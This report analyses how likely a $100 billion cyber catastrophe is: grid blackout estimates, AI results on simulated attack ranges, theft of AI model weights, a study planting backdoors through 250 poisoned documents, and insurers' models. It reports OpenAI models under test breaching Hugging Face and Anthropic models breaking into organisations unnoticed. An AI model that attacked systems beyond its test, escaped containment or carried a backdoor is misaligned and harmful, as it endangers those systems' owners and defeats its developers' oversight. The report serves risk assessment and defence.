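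The GovAI study puts the $100 billion blackout four orders of magnitude above any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Multiplying the number of people affected by the length of the outage gives a similar ratio. The 2015 attack caused about 1.4 million customer-hours without power, and the hypothetical blackout would cause 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many. The true ratio is somewhat lower because one customer is often a household of several people.

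A blackout in Caracas in January 2026 may narrow the gap. The city lost power while US forces were seizing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Georgia Tech attributes the outage to manipulation of the systems that control the flow of electricity. But even if three million people had been without power for a whole day, the $100 billion blackout would be more than 200 times larger. Ball (2025) told a congressional committee that no loss of customers' power in the United States had yet been attributed to a cyberattack.

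### Why Lloyd's arrived at a much larger figure

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario called *Business Blackout*. As Insurance Journal describes it, hackers destabilise the grid in the north-eastern United States and black out 15 states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without power. *Codific maps five cyber paths threatening power grids* (Salmon, 2026) puts the losses at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the extreme version. Compared with GovAI's figures, slightly fewer people lose power, but the damage is between 2.4 and more than ten times as large.

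Part of the difference comes from how long the power stays off, since the extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario has more damaged generators and a slower recovery than the others. But most of the difference seems to come from what Lloyd's counts as a loss. In the middle version, malware damages 50 generators, half the power is back within three days, and 90% is back after three weeks. If the recovery is steady between those dates, the average person spends about eight days without power, close to GovAI's week. Direct losses to businesses and households are $130 billion, also fairly close to GovAI's figure, although inflation since 2015 would add about 40%. The total for this version reaches $544 billion only because Lloyd's adds wider effects on the economy over the next five years.

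The long-term effects are real, but they are harder to estimate than lost sales during a blackout because they depend on how quickly companies make up lost production and whether customers come back. Whether to count them matters a great deal for anyone who uses $100 billion as a threshold. In the Lloyd's middle version, the total is about 4.2 times the direct losses. If the same ratio applied to GovAI's estimate, a week-long blackout affecting 24 million people would reach $100 billion.

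### Two ways to keep the power off for a week

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If they drift too far apart, protective devices disconnect generators and power lines to prevent damage. Each disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still running, which may then disconnect as well. This is called a cascading blackout. In August 2003, an accidental one left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Most had power again within two days, and official estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

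Van der Merwe analyses two ways an attacker could cause a much longer outage. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

Physical damage lasts because manufacturers build large transformers and generators to order, which takes months or longer, and utilities have few spares. But the protective devices exist to prevent such damage, so an attacker would have to defeat them at many sites. The software used in Kyiv in 2016 included a component meant to disable some of these devices so that restoring power would be dangerous, but the component failed because of programming errors. Damaging one or two plants would not be enough, since grid operators keep generating capacity in reserve. *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports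 that when the small British plant went offline for four days in 2026, the government said the wider energy system was not at risk.

A cascade can cut power to more people with less damage, but it leaves most of the equipment intact. To extend a two-day outage to seven days, the attackers would have to keep interfering while thousands of engineers tried to restart the grid. The engineers could operate switches by hand if necessary, as Ukrainian staff did in 2015.

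Researchers disagree about how easy it is to start a cascade. Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 18 specialists in grid security about four kinds of attack, and they disagreed widely about the likelihood and impact of each. One of the four uses hacked household appliances to raise demand suddenly. The original analysis of this attack suggested that a 2% jump in demand could cause a blackout, but later work found no effect at 1% and only a minimal one at 10%. An attacker would face the same uncertainty, and couldn't rehearse on a real grid without revealing the plan.

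### Why coordination is the main constraint

Van der Merwe's GovAI study concludes that the main constraint on a grid attack is organisational. Attackers would have to combine many kinds of skill and coordinate their use against dozens or even hundreds of targets. The study found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either pathway, whereas Halstead and Righetti's study of computer worms, also from GovAI, found that the scarcity of elite exploits held back most attackers.

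Attacking even one utility takes a lot of work. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says attackers would need to research the utility, break into its office network, find a way from there to the control systems, and develop a means of disabling them. It expects this to take a broadly skilled team many months. The next utility may have different equipment and a different network. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, the US grid consists of three large interconnected systems, each with thousands of utilities, whose budgets and security standards vary.

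Attackers can reach many targets without much difficulty if they choose easy ones. The hackers who attacked American water systems in July 2026 reached at least 100 municipalities this way, but the effects were slight. A $100 billion attack on the grid would have to reach about as many sites and penetrate each one much more deeply.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario of a more limited attack, in which one of the world's most capable hacking organisations prepares to disable part of the US grid during a crisis. About a million customers lose power. The attackers aim to cause billions of dollars in losses while staying below the level that would make retaliation certain. A million customers might be 2.5 million people, one fortieth of the number in the GovAI estimate.

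A larger attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it. In the invented example below, the attackers have a 50% chance of gaining control of each target they try. At each target there is also a 2% chance that someone notices them and warns the rest of the industry in time. All these chances are independent.

| | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the attackers need to control | 10 | 50 |
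| Targets they try | 24 | 120 |
| Chance of controlling enough of them | 85% | 97% |
| Chance that nobody notices in time | 62% | 9% |
| Chance of both | 52% | 9% |

The attackers can make up for failures by trying more targets, but every extra target increases the risk of discovery. If the chance of discovery at each target were 5% instead of 2%, the smaller attack would still succeed in about one in 4 attempts, and the larger one in about one in 500.

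The assumption of independence matters most. If every utility used the same monitoring product and the attackers had found a reliable way past it, they would probably go unnoticed everywhere or be discovered everywhere. In the extreme case, the larger attack would have a 98% chance of going unnoticed rather than 9%. CSIS describes the fragmentation of the US grid as an obstacle to uniform security, and it surely is one for everyday attacks, because it leaves small utilities with weak defences. But it also makes it harder for one method to work against the whole grid.

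Changes to the grid could make a catastrophic attack harder or easier. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries can make the grid more resilient because an adversary would have to disrupt many more targets to cause a blackout. That is true if the targets are separate. *Compromising 5.4% of Texas’ Battery Fleet Could Black Out the Grid* (Alger, 2026) describes a model by Centrii, a vendor, in which attackers who compromise about 1,500 battery units affect 30 million people and cause up to $65 billion in damage. If a few companies control those units remotely with the same software, the attackers may need to break into only those companies. The damage figure looks high, because at GovAI's cost per person-day, $65 billion would mean about 15 days without power for all 30 million people.

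### How AI performs in simulated attacks

Tests of AI models show rapid progress on the individual steps. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). To steal data from a protected database, the AI has to work through 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, alone and with standard hacking tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

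In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack The Last Ones, completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder. But it failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the AI began with access to them.

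AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power grid. The AI has to gain administrative control of the company's research computers. The designers deliberately provided no attack route, so the models had to find their own.

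*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised new techniques, ran experiments and built their own tools. But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers in front of them. However, better tools or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

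Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded 18% to 32% of the time, less often than the best foreign open-weight model (36%). Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell why some did better than others. The company also works in a market that benefits from alarm about such attacks. Most importantly, it tested only planning, and a plan that looks complete can still fail when a controller behaves differently from its manual.

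The consultancy Booz Allen tested whether AI models could carry out attacks on industrial systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory and moved physical equipment. In one case, the AI got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes another test, in which Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers of a kind that water utilities use.

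Together these results are good evidence that AI can carry out much of an attack on one poorly defended site. They provide little evidence about a week-long blackout, because none of them involved dozens of separately run organisations, an intrusion that had to stay hidden for months, or engineers working to restore the power. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, concludes that useful assessments now probably need active defenders to detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

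### Could large numbers of AI agents do the coordinating?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI programs could search continuously for weaknesses, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on many targets at once. If so, AI would ease the constraint that van der Merwe considers most important.

A large operation needs many skilled people, and AI agents can probably already do some of their work cheaply. At $168 each, 200 runs like those on Zero Energy would cost about $34,000. Agents can also work on all the targets at once and study the unfamiliar equipment at each. *Introducing SOLVE+*, in which the AI-testing company Irregular proposes a way to score attack scenarios, mentions a recent swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries without human control. Britain's NCSC has also seen "a marked rise" in real AI-assisted attacks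 since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But those attackers were after separate victims, so they didn't have to coordinate hundreds of intrusions as part of one plan.

Better agents would help attackers more than additional ones, which don't by themselves make an attack harder to notice. In the invented example, doubling the number of agents working on the 120 targets might let the attackers finish sooner but would change nothing in the table. If better agents raised the chance of controlling each target from 50% to 90%, the attackers could try 60 targets instead of 120, and the larger attack's chance of success would rise from 9% to 29%. Agents that made fewer suspicious movements would help further, but in most of the tests above, nobody was watching for such movements.

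The attackers would also need to know the grid well enough to choose targets whose combined loss would cause a lasting blackout. Researchers with years of experience get conflicting answers from their models about which targets those are. A capable AI might build a better model, but it would still need accurate data on how the equipment is set up, and it could not test the result in advance. Sustaining the blackout would be even harder, because the agents would have to respond to whatever the repair crews did, including disconnecting the computers and working by hand.

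Using many agents therefore weakens the coordination constraint but doesn't remove it. The GovAI study came out in July, before the Zero Energy results, so the need for skilled labour is probably less of a constraint now. We would learn much more about the rest of the coordination constraint from a test in which agents had to hold access to 20 differently equipped, actively defended utilities for a month than from another success on a single network.

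### Why a $10 billion attack may be a better threshold

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for it alone. An AI system that let less skilled attackers do that much damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. AI's effect on the most capable states is unclear, because they may already be able to carry out such an attack and hold back for fear of retaliation or escalation.

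The argument about less skilled attackers is convincing as long as developers also test for the other dangers and act on what they find. The argument about states applies mainly in peacetime. Some attackers in between, perhaps including Iran's hackers, have a motive and some skill but lack the staff for a large operation. Cheap, competent agents could help them more than a leading state, which already has the staff, or a small group, which would still need someone to plan the whole operation.

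According to the GovAI study, grid attacks that cause $10 billion in losses appear qualitatively easier and may provide more useful capability thresholds. At the study's cost per person-day, $10 billion equals 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. The 2003 blackout came close to that by accident, even though most of the equipment was undamaged and no one was trying to prolong the outage. An attacker might therefore reach $10 billion by starting a large cascade, without having to stop repair crews from restoring power.

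A $10 billion attack would still cause about 1,200 times as many hours without power as the 2015 attack in Ukraine. But the abilities it requires are closer to those that developers can test now, such as breaking into several utilities and operating unfamiliar industrial equipment. If developers waited for evidence that a model could help sustain a week-long blackout of 100 million people, they might release several models that could help cause a shorter one.

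## What if the target is an AI system?

An attacker would have to successfully attack dozens or hundreds of utilities to black out 100 million people, but only one company to steal the world's most capable AI model. The company's services would keep running, and it might never find out about the theft. Most of the harm would come later and fall on other people. Incident statistics record known victims and their losses, so they describe such an attack very poorly.

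There are also very few targets. Suppose ten companies train models close to the best available, and each one's chance of having a model stolen rises from 1% to 10% a year. The expected number of thefts then rises from 0.1 to 1 a year, an increase nobody would notice among 10,000 recorded incidents. Even at the higher rate, a separate count of thefts from AI developers would be zero in about 35% of years.

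Besides stealing a model, an attacker could secretly alter it, or break into a platform that thousands of organisations use to access AI.

### Theft of model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company can change a stolen password or restore encrypted files from a backup, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

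In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 methods that could help a thief, from forged emails to bribery and armed break-ins. It divides attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, keep the same classes:

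| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
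| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate but not a leading intelligence agency. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against class 5, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

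Developers don't publish their levels. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. If that is still roughly right, states are the main danger. According to RAND's classification, the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year. That is many times the number of leading AI developers, so these states' priorities would limit them more than their capacity would. These are expert judgements, though, and the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

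Model weights are large, so a slow connection can delay their theft. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. A developer can give the computers that hold the weights a slow physical link to the outside and still serve users, because the text a model sends them takes up very little space. RAND recommends work on such limits. They give defenders time to notice a theft, if somebody is watching and no less secure copy exists elsewhere.

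No such limit protects the ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable are short enough to reveal in a phone call or a conversation at a party, which leaves the developer with no intrusion to report. Unlike stolen weights, which are useful immediately, a stolen technique helps only someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it in every later model.

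### Thefts that nobody discovers

RAND warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ordinary companies miss intrusions too. Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and The Deep View reports that none had noticed.

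A record of no known thefts is much less reassuring if some thefts go undiscovered. Suppose ten developers have each held valuable weights for three years and none has discovered a theft. If developers discovered every theft, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 10% a year for each company, or one theft a year across the industry. If they discovered only one theft in five, the same record would be compatible with as many as five thefts a year, though the true number is probably far lower.

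The databases would also record the later harm from a stolen model under other headings. Suppose a thief sells the model to extortionists, who use it to break into 500 companies over two years, at an average cost of $2 million per company. The databases would show $1 billion in ordinary ransomware losses, and probably no theft of a model.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security company a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited business software made by other companies. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

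Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that customers' conversations, source code and model weights remained safe. According to the statement quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, which makes the 12 hours less impressive. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws and thought Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

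A database of breaches might list this as a minor leak of staff and business data, with no ransom and little direct loss. Or it might classify the case as a security test and leave it out. Chowdhary describes the work as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules.

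Neither entry would record how many barriers still stood between the agents and the weights, which is what an analyst of near misses in the nuclear tradition would most want to know. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number either. There may have been many, since a sensible developer keeps its weights well separated from its sales software.

The entry also wouldn't show how valuable the information the agents reached was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list internal documents and communications among the places where algorithmic insights are found, and the experts they consulted were most worried about human sources. Meeting transcripts could contain a valuable technique, and salary records could help a foreign agency choose whom to bribe. Nothing public shows that Cathedral's agents found such a technique or that anyone has misused the data. But the intrusion wasn't necessarily harmless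 just because the weights were safe.

### Tampering with training data or models

If an attacker tampers with a model, the changes can reach everyone who uses it. Language models learn largely from text on the public internet, so an attacker can try to influence one by publishing text online, without breaking into any system.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this might take. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to try to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

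A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, it would have taken over 5,000 documents to poison the largest models. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of those models' training text. Developers therefore can't assume that a very large training set protects a model from a small number of poisoned documents.

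The experiment shows that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. It doesn't show that 250 would be enough for today's much larger models, or for a far more harmful backdoor, such as one that puts a hidden flaw in every program a model writes for a bank. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and further training before release might weaken or remove the backdoor.

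Attackers can also tamper with the software that developers use to build models. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks on the software supply chain, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. They thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for the two weakest classes. Their ratings concern attempts to steal insights, so they are only indirect evidence about sabotage.

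A backdoor in a model could be harder to find than the one in XZ Utils, which slowed down logins and left altered code that programmers could read. A backdoor in a model's weights needn't slow it down, and nobody can read those billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Testers who never use the trigger phrase may see only normal behaviour. Even a strange answer is weak evidence of a backdoor, because generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour, as the National Academies point out, and sometimes surprises even expert users.

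Breach statistics would probably omit tampering with a model through public text, because it involves no intrusion. If an attacker later used the backdoor against a thousand companies, each might report it as a software failure. An investigator would have to notice that they all used the same model, and then show that the failures did not come from a mistake by its developer.

### Platforms that many organisations depend on

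AI platforms share the general danger of common-mode failure, and agents add to it. An agent that answers email, changes code or pays invoices needs permission to do so, so a company that runs agents for others may hold credentials for thousands of customers' systems. If an attacker broke into such a company and used those credentials against 5,000 customers, who lost $2 million each, the total loss would be $10 billion. An incident database could record this as one modest breach at the platform and 5,000 break-ins through stolen credentials, and an analyst who treated them as independent would badly misjudge the chance of a repeat.

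In July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform distributes AI models and data, reported that an AI-driven intrusion had reached some of its internal datasets and service credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then attributed the attack to its own models under test, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

In ordinary statistics, this would count as one breach at one technology company, with limited data exposed. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, and it verified that its published software was clean. A record based on the data exposed would be accurate but would reflect little of the possible harm, which depends on how many organisations download models from the platform and how soon they would have noticed a change.

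The attacker would also be hard to classify in the entry. Databases usually distinguish criminals, states, activists and insiders, and researchers use those groups to judge who is willing to attack. A developer that loses control of a model during a test fits none of them. States and criminals are restrained by fear of retaliation and the wish to be paid, but these motives don't explain how often such accidents happen. Counting the tests and checking how well developers contain them would be more useful than surveying hostile groups.

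Even a developer with strong defences relies on other people's software. On 31 March 2026 attackers compromised Axios, a widely used programming tool unrelated to the news outlet. OpenAI was among the companies affected, and NE Herald reports that OpenAI tightened how Mac computers verify that its applications are genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that attackers had reached user data or altered its software, so the case adds little or nothing to recorded losses. It deserves more attention as a near miss, because an attacker who could pass off a malicious program as a genuine OpenAI application might reach a great many people.

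### Would a stolen model make a catastrophe more likely?

No publicly known theft of a leading model's weights has led to a catastrophe, but weights have leaked. In its 2024 study, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. Mistral blamed its January 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a break-in, so a count of intrusions would have missed both.

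These cases are decent evidence that publicly releasing a 2023 model's weights doesn't quickly lead to disaster, but they can't show the same for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. We also can't conclude that no models have been stolen just because there has been no known catastrophe, since a spy agency with a stolen model has good reason to use it quietly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise a more serious doubt. The best of them trail the leading closed models by only months, so a thief gains only a temporary lead over people who wait. Suppose a stolen model adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a $100 billion attack until an open-weight model catches up. The theft adds $500 million of expected harm if that takes six months, and $2 billion if it takes two years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed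 to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a stolen model after two years with an eighth of the original computing power.

So protecting weights usually delays attackers' access to similar capabilities by months, but that delay may matter a great deal. Someone who stole Mythos Preview the week it was announced would have erased much of the head start Anthropic meant to give defenders. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, whose lead over free models is longer than a comparison of published models suggests.

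The small gap is also irrelevant to tampering, because the harm from a poisoned model depends on how many organisations trust it, not on whether it is the most capable. Open-weight models may be easier to tamper with, since anyone can alter a copy and offer it under a similar name.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle for a thief than for a developer because the thief skips training, which is very expensive for a leading model. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at its simulated corporate takeover, which would cost less than $500 at that price. Today's models may cost more to run,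 and a thief would probably run them less efficiently than the developer does.

The thief also needs hardware. Holding two terabytes of weights in memory takes at least 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most hobbyists couldn't get that many, but a criminal syndicate with a million dollars could probably rent them, and a state could do so easily. Computing power matters much more if the thief wants to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once, or to use the model for AI research on the scale of its developer. A state with few data centres would therefore get less from a stolen model than the developer does, though it might want only a few well-chosen operations.

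## How do experts estimate the chance of a cyber catastrophe?

No incident record contains a $100 billion cyberattack, and the theft of an AI model may never be recorded. Analysts can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from smaller losses, but the result is unreliable if catastrophes have different causes. Insurers therefore simulate disasters that haven't happened, researchers ask specialists what they consider possible, and risk analysts divide an attack into steps and estimate the chance of each.

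### Insurers' catastrophe models

An insurer can cover thousands of unrelated break-ins with other customers' premiums. A common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many customers, is more dangerous because thousands may claim at once. To estimate that danger, modelling firms write an *event set*, a list of possible disasters, each with an annual probability. They combine it with a database of the cloud services and software that each insured company uses. For an event that disables one cloud service for three days, for example, they look up which customers depend on that service and calculate what their policies would pay.

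A computer then simulates the coming year perhaps 10,000 times, with events occurring at random at their assigned rates. The modellers rank the simulated years by total loss. The 50th-largest loss is the *1-in-200-year loss*, because 0.5% of the simulated years are at least that bad. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss this large. The figure doesn't show how much larger the losses were in the 49 worse years.

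An invented event set shows how much depends on the rates:

| Event | Chance per year | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long cloud outage | 2% | $5 billion |
| Fast-spreading worm | 0.6% | $15 billion |
| Worm that destroys data | 0.2% | $40 billion |

If we ignore years with two events, the annual chance of losing at least $15 billion is 0.8% and the chance of losing $40 billion is 0.2%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $15 billion. If another modeller puts the chance of the destructive worm at 0.6% instead of 0.2%, the 1-in-200-year loss rises to $40 billion. Twenty years without such a worm would do little to show which rate is right.

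Real models cover many more events. *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, used 23 types of disaster from the modelling firm CyberCube. According to Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019), a long outage at a major cloud provider could cost $14.3 billion, and a large-scale loss of data could cost more than $22 billion. An insurer still needs to know how likely each event is.

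In 2023 Guy Carpenter compared the three longest-established commercial models, using its own database of 1.8 million policies. Carrier Management (2023) gives the range of results for the global market:

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-50-year loss | $5.5 billion | about $24 billion |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $15.6 billion | $33.4 billion |

The whole market collected about $14 billion a year in premiums, which is less than even the lowest 1-in-200-year estimate. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) reports that the spread of estimates had narrowed since the broker's previous comparison, but its analysts still warned insurers not to take the models at face value.

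The models' estimates are closer together for the rarer loss, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Once an event is large enough for many customers to reach their policy limits, a worse one adds little to what insurers pay. Limits and exclusions probably also explain why the modelled losses grow slowly. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, a loss four times rarer would be about seven times larger, but even the highest 1-in-200-year estimate is only about six times the lowest 1-in-50-year estimate.

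Insured losses therefore don't measure total damage. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, yet Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) lists it among events with relatively limited or sector-specific effects on claims. If insurers paid a fifth of the damage in a 1-in-200-year event, the 2023 estimates would imply total damage of $78 billion to $167 billion. The annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would then be above 0.5% in some models and below 0.5% in others.

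Models differ partly because they count different things. Insurance Business' *Beazley, Munich Re, Gallagher Re unveil cyber risk model for malware events* describes three companies' attempt to build a more transparent model, which applies three malware scenarios to an artificial portfolio of policies. Munich Re said that existing models often estimate economic losses, or include events that cyber policies usually exclude, such as cloud outages caused by widespread power failures. Political judgements can also matter. Guy Carpenter (2025) worked with the modelling firm Guidewire Cyence on a loss curve for the US market, and its paper also considers the effects of cutting federal cyber agencies' funding.

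### The CyberCube and Munich Re survey

In 2025, CyberCube and Munich Re published a survey that asked 93 cybersecurity experts to judge which extreme outcomes were possible, as well as what was typical. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* presents the survey as a way to test modelling assumptions where data are scarce or don't exist.

ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that many experts would not be surprised by another outbreak on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya. They would be surprised if malware infected 10% of the world's computer systems and shocked if it infected 25%, though they consider even that possible. They would expect a very large outbreak to reach 5% of systems within a week, and consider reaching that level in 12 hours extreme but not impossible.

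The range between the unsurprising outbreak and the surprising one is very wide. If the world has about two billion computers, 10% is 200 million, roughly 300 times as many as NotPetya infected. The $10 billion and $100 billion thresholds may both fall within that range.

The labels also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. One expert may call a 5% annual chance surprising, while another reserves the word for 0.5%. A modeller who turns "surprising" into a rate has to choose between such figures, which can change the expected harm tenfold. CyberCube's *Key Insights Into Systemic Cyber Risk* says that severe malware "could infect 25% of systems", with defences limiting full compromise to about 15%. A reader who didn't see the experts' label, "shocking", could easily mistake the 25% for a forecast.

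The answers about cloud failures are easier to use because many are amounts. Experts thought outages of a few hours to a few days were plausible and longer ones unlikely. They estimated that a company could lose 1% of its annual revenue if its most important cloud provider failed for one day. That is nearly four days' revenue, so it must include more than the sales missed during the outage. Half of them thought a five-day outage would cost at least seven times as much as a one-day one. If 10,000 companies with annual revenues of $100 million each relied on the same provider, these estimates imply that they could lose $10 billion in a one-day outage and at least $70 billion in a five-day one.

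The experts thought strong security practices could make a company 50% to 80% less likely to suffer in a widespread malware attack. They rated patching, separating parts of a network and keeping backups as the most effective measures. These estimates can help insurers set an individual company's premium, but they may apply less well to smaller firms outside the US because the sample leaned towards large companies and US organisations.

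Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) reports answers from more than 9,500 people in 20 countries on topics such as their awareness of cyber risk and dependence on technology, but it doesn't update the estimates above.

Few public forecasts estimate the probability of a large cyber event. One that does is the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti, in which the median estimate for a $10 billion worm in 2026 was 41% among experts and 15% among superforecasters. A modeller who had only one group's answer would not have known how much it depended on who was asked.

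### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

An expert may find it easier to estimate a gang's chance of getting into a small company than the chance of a global disaster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI and collaborators, uses such narrow questions to build nine models. Each one multiplies four factors:

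expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each factor by 50%, expected harm would be about five times as high.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other computers. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty in two tests. The tests are Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws.

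Nine human experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

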